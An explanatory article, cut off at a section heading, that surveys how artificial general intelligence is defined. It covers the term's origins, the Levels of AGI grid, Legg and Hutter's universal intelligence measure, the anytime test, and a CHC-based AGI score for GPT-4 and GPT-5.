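# How artificial general intelligence is defined: capability, cognitive, economic, process and embodiment approaches

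## The term AGI and the choices every definition makes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system whose intelligence is general, unlike that of a program that only plays chess or filters spam. Researchers have used the term for about twenty-five years without agreeing on what "general" and "intelligence" require. In September 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that in his view the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Other experts denied it within days. The disagreement was more about what the term means than about what the new system, GPT-6 Astra, can do.

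In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), Brockman called AGI a "blurry thing" for which people have their own definitions. He recalled that OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a moment everyone would recognize.

### Where the term came from

The aim is older than the term AGI. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of something observable. In his "imitation game", now known as the Turing test, a person converses in writing and tries to tell whether the replies come from a human or a machine. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, object that in practice the test often shows how easy people are to fool. Large language models,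 the text-predicting networks behind modern chatbots, already pass some versions of it. Morris and colleagues still follow Turing in focusing on what a machine can do, because that is easier to measure than whether it thinks.

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote the paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, and it discusses the arms race that self-replicating factories and automated armies might set off. By advanced AGI he meant systems that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", handle general knowledge, and be of use in almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. He went on to say that such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious, so long as they could replace people in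 tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle. This counts against Morris and colleagues' reading of the phrase about the brain's complexity as a requirement about how the machine works.

AI researchers arrived at the phrase separately. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities, under the working title "Real AI". In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel said he thought the title was too edgy because narrow AI is real AI too. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) dates the suggestion to 2001. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, puts it at "2002 or so" and says he heard of Gubrud's paper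 only years later.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured a rival phrase, "strong AI". Goertzel and Pennachin disliked it because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed too dismissive a term for a champion chess program, and because the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether computers have minds. Another attraction of "general" was that it recalled the g factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel admitted that the word is an overstatement, since every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

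Some researchers also used the term to distinguish their work from the rest of the field. In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that their work differed from "run-of-the-mill" AI research because it explicitly aimed to engineer general intelligence soon. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as an attempt to return to the field's original goal after projects like Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative. She says it implied that everyone else was wasting their time, although some of the "narrow" work on games later helped the whole field.

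Goertzel and Pennachin's definition has little in common with Gubrud's. They meant systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that solve complex problems in many contexts and learn to solve new ones that were unknown to them when they were created. Legg's definition is plainer. Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, give it as a machine "able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do".

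A program might run factories and plan battles as well as any human, and learn whatever facts the work requires, without understanding its own workings. It would be an AGI by Gubrud's definition, which requires no competence outside such work. It would not meet Goertzel and Pennachin's definition, because it lacks self-understanding. Whether it meets Legg's depends on what else people can typically do, such as following a novel or calming an angry customer, and whether the program can do those things too.

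### What anyone defining AGI has to decide

OpenAI has at times described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, responded by asking which humans are meant, what the systems are smarter at, under what conditions, and with what tools. Anyone who defines AGI has to either answer these questions or leave them to the reader.

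Every definition of AGI has to choose what to measure. Suppose an AI system prepares tax returns. An evaluator could measure its output by checking whether the returns are correct, its ability by testing the reasoning and memory that the work draws on, or its value by finding out what clients would pay for the service. She could also measure its learning by changing the tax code and seeing how much practice the system needs before its returns are correct again. These measures can give very different results. A program whose developers wrote every rule by hand may produce perfect returns and save its owner a lot of money without learning anything.

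A definition must also specify which tasks count. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected that machines would soon "read Shakespeare" and "grease a car". Legg's definition covers only cognitive tasks, so it includes the first but not the second. Limiting a definition to cognitive tasks still leaves open which ones to include. The framework of Morris and colleagues has levels and percentiles, but as Scientific American pointed out, it does not specify which tasks to use or how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one.

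"Human level" means little without a reference group of people to compare the system with. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a system's English writing only with that of fluent, literate people. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Both papers come from Google DeepMind and share several authors, including Legg and Morris, but their reference groups can give very different results. A system that knows as much chemistry as a mediocre undergraduate would outperform most of a representative sample, since few of them studied the subject after school, but would do worse than nearly every working chemist.

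A threshold specifies how well a system must do on each task and on how many tasks it must do so, two requirements that writers often conflate. For what Morris and colleagues call "Competent AGI", a system must reach at least the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, so it can still fail outright on the rest. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the human median on all ten of the mental faculties they list, so a system that falls short on even one does not fit the description. The difference between "most" and "all" matters a good deal for AI systems because their abilities are uneven.

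It also matters whether a test evaluates a model or a system. The model is the trained network, while the system is the model together with its tools, memory and surrounding software. Evaluators reach the model through a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory during a test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives an example from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments that come without instructions. The same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning state between requests. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its parts and because people use those parts together. They concede that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

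The last choice is whether a system must be in actual use or only demonstrate that it could be. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested an "employment test", in which programs do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He then required only a demonstration that programs could automate those jobs, whether or not anyone used them that way. Morris and colleagues agree, because law, ethics or custom may prevent a capable system from being used for a job. That seems right for a definition of what a system can do, but the definition then depends on how closely the demonstration resembles the job. Burnell and colleagues warn that cognitive tests are no substitute for trying a system in the workflow where it will operate.

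### Definitions, operationalizations, tests and benchmarks

People arguing about AGI often conflate definitions, operationalizations, tests and benchmarks. A definition gives the meaning of the term. An operationalization makes it measurable by naming tests and thresholds. A test is a procedure that a system can pass or fail, or on which it earns a score. A benchmark is a standardized set of tasks with fixed scoring, used to compare systems.

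Nilsson's idea shows how a definition, an operationalization and a benchmark fit together. The definition is that a machine of human-level intelligence can do the jobs people do. MIRI's *What is AGI?* sketches an operationalization, which is to draw up a canonical list of economically important jobs and write a vocational exam for each. One such exam would be the test for the American commercial driver's licence, which has written and driving parts. A fixed set of tasks from these exams, scored the same way for every system, would be a benchmark.

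Each step loses something or adds something arbitrary. Turing's game has no single pass mark. MIRI expected Hugh Loebner's $100,000 prize to require roughly that a program fool half the judges in a 30-minute free conversation, while also interpreting sound and pictures. None of those numbers follows from the idea of intelligence. Goertzel and others have proposed quite different tests for the same concept. In the "coffee test", a robot enters an ordinary American home and works out how to make coffee. In the "robot college student test", it enrols at a university, takes classes and earns a degree.

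Experts have misjudged the gap between a test and the definition behind it before. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They added that there might be some trick that worked for chess but was uninformative about thought, and they turned out to be right. Psychologists call the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure its construct validity. A bar exam may have construct validity for law graduates but not for a machine. Mitchell argues that a machine with a given score cannot necessarily do what a person with that score can do. ARC Prize, the organization behind ARC-AGI-3, was similarly cautious about its own benchmark and declined to call Astra an AGI based on its result.

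### Performance and generality

Performance is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with people. Generality is the breadth of tasks on which it reaches a stated level of performance. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, separates the two with a pair of familiar machines. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else. The first large language models were barely articulate, yet they would attempt almost any request that someone could put into words. Improving the calculator's arithmetic would not have made it more general, and the early chatbots were already broad before they were much good. (Morris and colleagues file calculator software under "No AI", which does not affect the comparison.)

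Performance and generality are separate dimensions, but how general a system is depends on the level of performance required. Morris and colleagues judged in September 2023 that ChatGPT and its competitors matched the median skilled adult at short essays and simple coding, and on most other tasks did about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Those chatbots were therefore general by the standard of an unskilled person but narrow by that of the median skilled adult. This difference in standards explains much of a dispute from the same year, in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that language models already were AGI because of their breadth, and Morris and colleagues replied that breadth without reliability was not enough.

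Breadth is also more than a count of skills. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI" that engineers build by combining the best narrow programs available. It would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most, and it might not be able to apply what it learned in one domain to another. Adding more programs would let it do more tasks but would not give it that ability. Whether it would count as AGI once it could do enough tasks depends on what a definition measures, and each of the main approaches measures something different.

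| Approach | What it measures | Unit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Range and quality of tasks done | Tasks on which the system reaches a stated human percentile | Morris and colleagues: at least the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks |
| Cognitive | Match with the abilities of the human mind | Score on each ability, relative to a human sample | Burnell and colleagues: ten cognitive faculties |
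| Economic | Capacity to do paid work | Jobs or work tasks, or their market value | OpenAI's charter: outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work" |
| Learning and adaptation | Response to unfamiliar problems | Skill gained, or goals achieved, for the experience, prior knowledge and computation used | Goertzel, quoted by MIRI: achieving complex goals "using limited computational resources" |
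| Embodiment | Intelligence that includes a body | Tasks completed by sensing and acting in a physical environment | The coffee test |

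## Capability definitions: range of tasks and level of performance

Capability definitions describe AGI only by what a system can do. The best known is "Levels of AGI", a framework that Morris and colleagues published in 2023 and have since revised. They compared nine earlier proposals, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and drew from them six principles that they think any definition of AGI should satisfy.

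### The six principles

Morris and colleagues want a definition of AGI to describe capabilities rather than processes, so a system need not think like a person or be conscious to qualify. They want the definition to require both generality and performance, but only on cognitive tasks. In their view, physical skills make a system more general but are not required for AGI.

"Levels of AGI" requires a general system to have metacognitive abilities, which include learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help and working out what other people are thinking. It includes learning because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use, so a general system has to pick up some skills later. The rest of the definition concerns what a system can do now.

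The remaining principles are about testing. It is enough for a system to demonstrate an ability, as in Nilsson's employment test. Tests should have ecological validity, meaning that they resemble tasks people value in real life, including social and artistic tasks that are hard to score automatically. The definition should also mark stages of progress instead of a single endpoint. This follows the example of SAE International, an engineering standards body whose scale of driving automation gives regulators and carmakers a common vocabulary for partly automated cars.

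The principle of rating a system by its potential can conflict with the principle that tests should resemble ordinary use. Morris and colleagues estimate that DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, performs at an expert level, but add that it may be merely competent in practice because most users cannot write prompts that get the best out of it. The first principle supports the higher rating and the second supports the lower one, and Morris and colleagues do not say which principle should take priority.

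### The grid of levels

The framework is a grid. Its rows are levels of performance, and its two columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
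| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from around 1970 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
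| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

A general system's level is the minimum performance it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. The top level also allows for skills that no human has, such as communicating with animals by analysing their calls.

Because the grid has several levels, it can accommodate definitions that seem to contradict one another. Morris and colleagues place the view that language models already are AGI at Emerging. They suggest Competent as the best match for many older conceptions, including Legg's, and for the proposal by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman that a capable AI should be able to turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. They match OpenAI's charter to Exceptional but do not explain why it belongs that high. A system at the median would still do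 worse than half of skilled workers, so "outperform humans" in the charter plausibly requires more than Competent. If the phrase means outperforming the average worker, however, the charter would belong much lower.

The charter also requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as a separate scale, which runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an independent agent. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible but does not require it. An Exceptional AGI used only as a tool would still be an AGI.

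The framework's ratings of actual systems have hardly changed. The revised text renames the fourth level, formerly "Virtuoso", and cites a 2025 paper for the new name, but it still lists chatbots as Emerging and describes Competent AGI as "not yet achieved". *Do we already have AGI?*, an early 2026 essay by Todd, cites this as evidence that AGI had not arrived. It is weak evidence about current systems, because the revised text still dates its assessment of language models to September 2023 and names models from that period. Rating a 2026 system requires applying the framework again.

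### How many tasks are "most tasks"?

Suppose a system scores above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on six of ten cognitive tasks and at the 30th percentile on the other four. If "most tasks" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI. If it means nearly all, the system is only an Emerging AGI, because its scores on the four weaker tasks are below the median.

This system can't be rated Competent, however "most" is interpreted. It reaches the median on the same six tasks on which it reaches the 90th percentile, so it qualifies for both Competent and Expert or for neither. "Emerging" also seems a poor description of its performance on the other tasks. Someone at the 30th percentile of working accountants does the job better than three in ten of them, and much better than an unskilled person could, but the scale has no level between Emerging and Competent.

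Statements by Morris and colleagues support both readings. They say that an evaluator can assume a system has a given level of generality if it passes "the majority" of a future benchmark at that level. When they discuss the pass mark itself, they expect it to be a "very high percentage", though probably not 100%, and decline to choose a number. They also say that finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot is enough to show that it is not an AGI at some level. Taken literally, this would disqualify a system with very few failures. The stricter reading fits their purpose better. They allow for failures because people's abilities are also uneven, and they expect any failures that remain by the end of a thorough test to be too specialised to matter.

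Even if "most" were defined as a precise percentage, evaluators would still need to agree on a list of tasks. If the evaluator in the example splits each of the four weak tasks into two, the same system excels at six tasks out of fourteen, or 43%. It is then no longer an Expert AGI, even if "most" means more than half.

Morris and colleagues don't list specific tasks, but they say the tasks should cover language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, creativity and learning new skills, and should include some open-ended tasks assessed by human judges. They want a "living benchmark" that testers can keep adding tasks to. This would make it harder for developers to prepare a system for a fixed test, but a system could also lose its rating when the test changed. They leave open whether some tasks, such as metacognitive ones, should be compulsory. Google DeepMind's 2026 cognitive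 framework is one attempt to specify more exactly what to test.

### Which people, and with what tools?

Because systems are compared with skilled adults, "Competent" is a much higher standard for some tasks than for others. Almost everyone can hold a conversation, so the median skilled speaker is an ordinary person, whereas the median person who can do research-level algebra is a professional mathematician.

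Todd defends the choice by arguing that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people picked at random. That is a good reason if the aim is to learn whether AI could replace workers, but it is less persuasive if the aim is to learn whether a machine has the general intelligence of a person, because no single person is skilled at everything on the list.

Morris and colleagues define Expert performance as at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults, but they rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its images are better than most people can draw. Under their definition, the comparison should be with people who have the skill of drawing, and outperforming the general public does not necessarily put a system at the 90th percentile of illustrators.

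A reader of Todd's essay raised a different objection, that human ability depends heavily on tools and time. An expert with pencil and paper can do far more mathematics than one without, and an expert with the software package Mathematica can do more still. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in the comparison should have tools, and suggest that it may depend on the task. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, it makes sense to compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. Machines can still be compared with people, but a percentile can't be interpreted unless the evaluator states what tools and how much time the people had.

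### Degrees of generality

The grid has six rows for performance but only two columns for generality. This is odd, because a range of tasks can be wider or narrower. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality "manifests in degrees rather than as a binary property". They propose five grades above zero:

- G.1: one task, such as a single game
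- G.2: a family of closely related tasks, such as board games
- G.3: several domains that draw on different cognitive abilities
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains
- G.5: all human cognitive tasks in all domains

They put AlphaGo, which plays only Go, at G.1 and a Waymo self-driving car at G.2, since driving combines several related tasks. Both would count as narrow on the older grid. They put ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3, along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later and more capable model that can also use tools.

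That tie shows why grades of generality cannot replace levels of performance. To earn a grade, an agent must operate "successfully" in its domains, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not attach a percentile to success. Their grades work better combined with percentiles. If the ten tasks in the earlier example stood for ten domains that cover human cognition, the system would be G.4 at the 90th percentile and G.5 at the 30th. An evaluator who reported both would describe the system accurately without deciding what "most" means. She would still need a list of domains, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not supply.

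### Universal intelligence

Sixteen years before he co-wrote "Levels of AGI", Shane Legg worked on a definition that needs neither a list of tasks nor a group of people to compare against. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and looked for what they had in common. They concluded that an agent's intelligence is its ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed this definition mathematically.

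In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter took the idea from animal testing, where an experimenter cannot explain the task to a rat and has to guide it with food. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one. If they are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

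Legg and Hutter include every environment whose behaviour, along with any element of chance in it, a computer program could describe. They cap the total reward available in each environment at 1 so that scores are comparable. Because there are infinitely many such environments, they cannot all have equal weight if the weights are to add up to 1, so some must count for more than others.

They decided that simpler environments should count for more, and they measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity, because there is usually no better way to produce it than to write it out in full. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The universal intelligence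 of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.

In a toy case with only two environments, the first has K = 3 and a weight of 1/8, and the second has K = 5 and a weight of 1/32.

| Agent | Reward where K = 3 | Reward where K = 5 | Weighted sum | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
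| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9/8 + 0.1/32 ≈ 0.116 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5/8 + 0.9/32 ≈ 0.091 | 0.7 |

B has the better plain average, but A is more intelligent by this measure because the simpler environment counts four times as much.

The measure ranks some easy cases sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low because it plays only chess and misses even trivial patterns elsewhere. A basic learning program that records which actions have led to reward scores higher, and a version that also stores its previous moves scores higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, scores highest. It weighs every possible environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, but no computer could run it.

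Legg and Hutter are much less sure how well people would score, because the human brain is specialised for the information that human senses provide. They wonder whether a person would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms. This matters for AGI because most definitions take human ability as the standard. Universal intelligence can rank agents on a single absolute scale, an ambition that the AI researcher François Chollet rejects, but it sets no minimum score for a system to count as an AGI.

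### Why nobody can calculate the score

An environment's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so finding it requires ruling out every shorter program. Checking means running those programs, and some may never stop. Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop, a question known as the halting problem. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this as one of two major limitations of universal intelligence. Legg later conceded in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), written with Joel Veness, that the measure is only a theoretical definition and not suitable for evaluating real agents directly.

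Legg and Hutter anticipated the objection that their definition of intelligence is uncomputable. They compared intelligence with randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any significant pattern, even though nobody can check a sequence for every pattern. If mathematicians instead defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter argued that it is better to define the concept cleanly and accept that tests only approximate it. This is a good defence of an uncomputable definition and a fair warning against defining AGI by a fixed benchmark. However, it works only if the definition itself is sound, which other objections dispute.

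### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on its programming language. For Kolmogorov complexity, the equivalent of a language is the reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, because one machine can simulate another using a translation program. This hardly matters for long strings, but it can matter a great deal in the formula for universal intelligence, where a difference of one bit doubles or halves a weight and a difference of ten bits changes it by a factor of about a thousand.

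Suppose that, in the toy case, a different reference machine reverses the two complexities, so that the first environment has K = 5 and the second K = 3. Agent A now scores about 0.041 and agent B about 0.128, so B ranks as more intelligent, although both agents behave exactly as before.

Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking of agents could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the effect can be when the machine is unrestricted. They described an environment that gives no reward forever after the first action AIXI would choose, and the maximum reward forever after any other first action. Some reference machine gives this environment almost all the weight. Under that machine, AIXI scores close to zero, and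 any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. By a related construction, an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Their examples use contrived machines, which they call unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of which machines are natural. One could insist on a machine that is easy to translate into some standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard. The proof therefore defeats Legg and Hutter's claim that their measure depends on no subjective criteria. The measure could still be useful, because researchers could agree on a machine and compare agents with it. But they would then be deciding how much weight each environment gets, much as benchmark designers decide which tasks to include.

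### Should simple environments count for more?

Legg and Hutter base their weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A more complicated formula also fits these numbers and gives 58 as the next, but that answer would count as wrong on an IQ test. They reason that if preferring simple explanations is part of intelligence, a measure of intelligence should reward agents for doing so, and it will if simpler environments carry more weight.

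*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses tying intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter's argument does have a gap here, because Occam's razor is a rule about what to believe when the evidence is incomplete. It does not show that success in a simple environment is a greater achievement, or matters more, than success in a complicated one. In their favour, some unequal weighting is unavoidable. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no method outperforms any other when averaged equally over all possible problems, so a measure that treated every problem alike could not distinguish an intelligent method from random guessing.

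The weights they chose fall steeply as complexity rises. A single environment with a complexity of 100 bits has a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and a program that simulated a hospital or a law firm would be far longer than 100 bits. An agent could therefore fail at such work with almost no effect on its score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects more broadly that the measure is biased toward agents that do well in simple environments. This is a serious fault in a definition of AGI, because the tasks that people most want an AGI to do are complicated.

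### The anytime intelligence test

José Hernández-Orallo had developed a practical test from similar mathematics in the late 1990s. His C-test consists of letter series of known complexity, such as "a, d, g, j", which continues with "m". A harder one is "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", which continues with "g" because it alternates between a series that goes backwards through the alphabet and one that skips every other letter going forwards. People's results correlated closely with their scores on a standard IQ test. Other research then showed that specialised programs could do reasonably well on some IQ tests, which suggested that a good score on such a test was not enough to show that a machine had general intelligence. The C-test also requires no planning, because test-takers only predict and never act.

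Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, tried to turn Legg and Hutter's interactive version into something that an examiner could actually run. They replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. An examiner can calculate this, because a program that runs for too long eventually becomes more complex than one already found, and she can stop it there. (*Measuring Intelligence through Games* suggests a similar substitute, the Speed Prior, which gives more weight to environments that a computer can simulate quickly.)

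An examiner also has to get a reliable score from a small number of environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore require environments that discriminate between good and bad agents, respond immediately to actions and offer balanced rewards, so that it makes sense to combine the results. This rules out environments with random rewards and those where an agent cannot recover from one early mistake. The test adapts to the agent's level and gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter's formula does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop at any time and have an approximate score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

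Because the test uses rewards to convey the task, it should in principle work for a child, an ape or a computer program. In one example, a chimpanzee sees a ball in one of three cells and gets a banana for pressing the matching button. A program could play the same game for points.

The anytime test solves the computability problem but not the reference machine problem. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that it measures general intelligence if "unbiased universal machines" generate the environments, and Leike and Hutter's later results show how hard it is to define an unbiased machine. Excluding environments with fatal mistakes would block the particular trick that reduces AIXI's score to zero, but such mistakes are possible in much real work, such as surgery and aviation. The test's artificial games also differ greatly from the familiar, valued tasks that Morris and colleagues ask for. A high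 score would be evidence that an agent can learn unfamiliar rules from rewards, but not that it could draft a contract or teach a class, which a capability definition of AGI must also cover.

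## Cognitive-science definitions: matching the abilities of a human mind

Anyone who defines AGI by a range of tasks has to choose the tasks, and Morris and colleagues left that choice open. Cognitive definitions list mental abilities instead of tasks. People use the same memory, reasoning and perception to file a tax return, follow a film or plan a holiday, so a machine that matched them in each of these abilities could presumably do most of what they do. The list comes from psychologists, who have worked on it for more than a century.

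### How psychologists infer abilities

Psychologists can't observe an ability such as reasoning directly, so they infer it by giving many tests to many people and checking which scores rise and fall together. For example, people with large vocabularies tend to know more facts, so scores on vocabulary and general knowledge tests might have a correlation of 0.7, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Scores on number series and picture puzzles might also correlate at 0.7, and every other pair of these four tests at 0.4. A simple explanation is that the first two tests draw on acquired knowledge and the other two on an ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Since all four scores correlate to some extent, both abilities may depend on something more general. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a small number of hidden variables, or factors, that would explain such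 a set of correlations.

Real test scores follow the same pattern. As Scientific American notes, people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, and many researchers attribute this to the g factor. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges the results of many such analyses in three layers. The top layer is the g factor. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), comprehension-knowledge (what someone has learned) and visual processing. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction and spatial scanning. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this scheme, explicitly or implicitly.

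CHC theory describes how people differ in cognitive ability. If everyone could do something equally well, scores for it would not vary or correlate with other scores, so factor analysis would miss the ability. The theory is therefore not a list of the mind's components. It may still be a good list of what an AGI needs, but that requires a separate argument.

### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to build a definition on CHC theory. Its co-authors include Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory. The paper defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". It compares the AI with one such adult, not with the combined skills of all of them, whereas "Levels of AGI" compares a system with different skilled people on each task.

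Hendrycks and colleagues test ten abilities, most of which correspond closely to broad abilities in CHC theory, and give each a maximum of 10 points. Under their definition, a system that scores all 100 points is an AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
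| Reading and writing | Letters and words, comprehension, composition, English usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, other people's beliefs, planning, adapting to new rules | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
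| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, avoiding false recall | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, calculating and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Most of the points depend on passing a threshold:

- Science is worth 2 points. To earn both, a system has to get the top mark on Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary school students take for university credit, in two of physics, chemistry and biology.
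- Induction is worth 4. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a pattern. Half the points are for puzzles in pictures and half for the same kind of puzzle in words. In each half, a result below the human median earns nothing, a result from the 50th percentile up to the 90th earns 1 point, and anything higher earns 2.
- Adaptation is worth 1. A system earns it by making fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the examiner changes the sorting rule without warning and says only whether each answer is right.
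- Avoiding hallucinations, or confident false statements, is worth 4. The system must hallucinate on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without searching the internet.

These thresholds are often higher than the definition implies. Many well-educated adults score below the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices and have never studied multivariate calculus, which the mathematics test includes. One memory test requires recalling at least 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words after two days' worth of other experiences. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything they test, rather than just someone with a degree. A system could therefore match an ordinary graduate in every respect without reaching 100%.

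A threshold also makes a zero hard to interpret. GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning, but it may still have been able to reason to some degree. For deduction, Hendrycks and colleagues set the pass mark at a human-level accuracy of 86% on a set of logic questions, so a system that gets half of them right earns the same zero as one that gets none. Similarly, a system loses all 4 points for hallucinations whether it hallucinates on 6% of questions or 60%.

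GPT-5's scores are uneven. It has 29 of the 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which people learn at school and which training text covers at length, but only 28 of the remaining 70. Its 30-point improvement over GPT-4 has several causes. Ten of those points are for visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it could not handle images or sound.

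These results are dated. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and comparable scores for the leading models of 2026 do not seem to exist. Newer models would probably score above zero on some of the tests where GPT-5 scored zero. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues describe their adaptation test as related to ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-6 Astra has since done well on ARC-AGI-3. But the adaptation test is worth only one point, and GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so no later progress in mathematics could raise the total. A newer model's score would depend largely on memory, vision, sound and speed.

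### Capability contortions

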